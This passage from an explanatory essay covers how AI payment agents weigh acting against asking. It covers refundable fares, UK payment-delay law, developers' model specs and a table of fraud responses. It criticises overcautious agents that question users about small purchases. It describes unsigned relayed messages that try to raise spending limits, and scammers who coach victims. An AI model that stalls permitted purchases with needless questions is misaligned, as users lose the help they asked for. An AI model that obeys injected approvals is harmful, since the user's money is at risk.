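For purchases, doing less can mean reserving an item, filling a cart or choosing a refundable fare. Suppose a flight costs $400, or $430 for a fully refundable ticket, and Dana would cancel an unwanted booking in time. If p is the probability that she wants the trip, the cheaper ticket has an expected loss of (1 − p) × $400. The refundable ticket costs her an extra $30 only if she wants the trip, so its expected cost is p × $30. It is the better choice when p is below 400/430, or about 93%. The agent may need a wider mandate to buy it, because a $400 limit doesn't cover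 the extra $30.

Splitting a payment is a weaker protection. Sending $100 of a $4,000 transfer first shows that the account exists and limits the loss from a wrong account number. It doesn't show that the account's owner is honest, so a successful first payment shouldn't reassure the agent.

### Payment delays and warnings in the UK

The UK has made delay part of its payments law. Banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Under the change described in Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since October 30, 2024, a bank can hold a payment for longer under these conditions:

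- By the end of the next business day, the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It needs more time to make enquiries with the customer or another relevant party.
- The delay lasts no longer than necessary.

Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) puts the maximum delay at three further days and says the bank may use that time only to decide whether to make the payment. According to Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*, the draft also required the bank to tell the payer about the delay as soon as possible, give a reason, and ask for whatever it needed from her.

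The government justified the delay by the victim's state of mind. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the responsible minister, who wanted time to reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". The government's press release, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, used the same image. A delay makes sense for a scam that depends on a live call, because a day later the caller has gone and Dana may have told her partner about it. It makes less sense for a romance scam that has lasted for months, because the victim can explain the payment just as sincerely a few days later.

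Delays also hurt honest customers, who may miss a house purchase or fail to pay a supplier. *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (Vixio, November 2024) reported that payment firms feared unintended consequences.

National totals can't show whether the rule works. Losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose in 2025, the first full year of the rule, but they might have risen more without it. The duty to reimburse victims also began in October 2024 and gave banks a separate reason to stop suspicious payments, so the totals reflect the effects of both.

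Evidence on warnings is also mixed. They do little for victims who trust the payee, as Fiona Philipp did. But clear explanations helped wallet users recognize risky requests, and losses from redirected payments fell after payee name checks began.

These results may differ because only some warnings tell the victim something new. Someone who believes she is already escaping a scam learns nothing from "Beware of scams", but a notice that the account belongs to a stranger contradicts the scammer's story. This may be why name checks help against redirected payments but do little against investment scams, where the victim sees the name she expects. Criminals moved to other kinds of scam, which could also explain the difference.

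An agent with an open mandate usually needs no special law to wait, but it can still follow the UK conditions. Before it holds a payment, it should have a specific reason and a plan for finding out more, and it should tell Dana when the hold will end. If nobody contacts her during the hold, she has some time to reconsider if she is a victim, but the agent gains little evidence.

### What developers tell their models

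Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Claude takes instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic, operators (companies or individuals that build on Claude) and users. When one copy of Claude directs others, it counts as their operator or user. Whatever the others send back counts only as information, as do emails, search results and tool outputs. Claude should take account of any instructions in this material without treating them as commands.

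These roles help an agent judge an approval passed on by another agent. Suppose an ordering agent gets the message "Dana approved the $80 price". If the message comes from the shopping agent that directs the ordering agent, it has roughly the standing of a user's instruction. If it comes from the shop's agent, it is a report by an interested party. But the right to give instructions doesn't make a statement about Dana true, so in both cases the ordering agent should find out how the sender learned of her approval. For an expensive or irreversible order, it should also look for her own reply.

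Anthropic also wants Claude to be more cautious about instructions that loosen its limits than about ones that tighten them. If a user's message contains a supposed operator instruction not to swear, Claude can follow it, because it would follow the same request from the user. The same approach suits mandates. An agent can pause if it gets an unsigned message saying Dana has canceled, but it shouldn't raise her limit because of an unsigned message saying she wants to pay more.

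In its constitution, Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, "even if asked to do so", or to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. Askell and Carlsmith, its main writers, want Claude to ask where there is genuine ambiguity. This fits the ask-or-act rule well, though the constitution gives no figures for p or L.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. On this description, an agent that only forwards a message has no authority of its own. OpenAI published a new version on October 29. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to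 human intent and oversight. The Spec is now organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has its own section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. An agent often learns of a relayed approval from one of these sources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. An apparently sincere message that Dana has approved a nonrefundable ticket is one such case.

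Both documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledges, in a passage that KIberblick quotes, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A provider that wants a guaranteed stop before large payments therefore has to build it outside the model.

The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard from September 2026, records the terms that a merchant offered and the terms that the agent accepted, and halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off (PYMNTS, *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*, 2026). These are sensible purchases to stop, because high value corresponds to a large L and unfamiliarity to a lower p. The sign-off works well for changes of mind, and for misunderstandings if the request for approval is clear. It is weak evidence if the person's phone is infected or a scammer is talking to them as they approve.

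### The complaint that questions defeat the purpose

Dana signed a mandate so that she could do other things. If her agent still asks about every purchase, she might as well buy the camera herself. She is also entitled to expect the agent to follow her instructions.

The drawbacks behind this complaint are real, and Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe. In the example of 10,000 instructions, 5% of the users who wanted the action didn't confirm it, so asking everyone held up 495 wanted purchases to stop 15 unwanted ones. Each needless question also makes later ones less useful, because people who get many prompts start approving them by habit. OpenAI found that frequent approval requests push users to switch off the checks, and that Auto-review cut the number of times Codex stops for a human about 200-fold.

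Under this rule, the complaint is mostly right. Suppose Dana's agent is 99% sure that she wants the $47 camera, and returning an unwanted one would cost her $10. Buying it at once has an expected cost of 10 cents, while asking her first costs $2. The agent should buy the camera without asking and send her a receipt with a link for returns. The same goes for most requests that are small, reversible and expected. If agents asked about every large payment to a new payee and nothing else, they would ask about 300 of the 9,940 validly signed instructions, or about 3%.

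But specific evidence can change the answer even on an ordinary purchase. A message that Dana's nephew already has a camera might lower p from 99% to 30%. The expected cost of acting is then $7, and asking a $2 question that catches nine bad cases in ten lowers the total expected cost to $2.70. Asking doesn't second-guess Dana's instruction, because she gave it before the message arrived.

It is harder to decide who should set c and L. A provider that earns a commission has a reason to set c too high and L too low, and a cautious one may do the reverse to avoid complaints. Users could instead set the thresholds for asking and acting directly, as LookOut let them do. In a wallet, the setting could be "ask me about anything over $200". A scammer would then tell Dana to raise the limit first, so a higher limit should take effect only the next day and a lower one immediately.

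### Responses by gap

Each response in the table assumes that the visible sign is strong enough, and the possible loss large enough, to justify its cost.

| Gap | Visible sign | Useful response | Useless response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else used the user's key | Account recovery and a new key shortly before an unusual mandate | Confirm through a device or number she had before the recovery | A prompt to the new device or address |
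| Malware controls the phone | A mandate signed at night with no matching request | Hold the payment and contact her through another device | Another fingerprint check on the same phone |
| The provider signed without her approval | No approval in the provider's records | Decline and report the fault | Verifying the signature again |
| The terms don't match her request | A ceiling of $80 after she asked for $50 | Show her both figures and have her enter the limit | Checking that the price is below $80 |
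| She misunderstood a term | Approval within two seconds, or a remark that contradicts the terms | State the worst result of this purchase in plain words | The same screen again, or a box to tick |
| Someone is threatening her | A sudden, very large transfer to a new payee | A fixed delay with neutral wording, then private contact with a person | An on-screen question about whether she is acting freely |
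| A carer or partner controls her decisions | Often none | A visit or call from someone who can speak with her alone | Prompts on a device that the carer or partner holds |
| A scammer has deceived her | A call about a "safe" account, or instructions to lie to her bank | Hold the transfer and have her call the bank on the number on her card | A general scam warning, or a yes during the call |
| The adviser manipulated her choice | The recommended product doesn't fit her original request | Show her alternatives from a source that earns nothing from the sale | A "Sponsored" label |
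| She may no longer want it | An old mandate, or news that the need has gone | One short question, or a reminder with a cancel button | Checking the expiry date |
| She canceled | A message from her, or a revoked entry in a status list | Decline | Relying on the signature, which is still valid |
| The purchase may already have gone through | An interrupted order with no receipt | Ask the shop whether the order exists | Trying again, or asking the user, who can't know |
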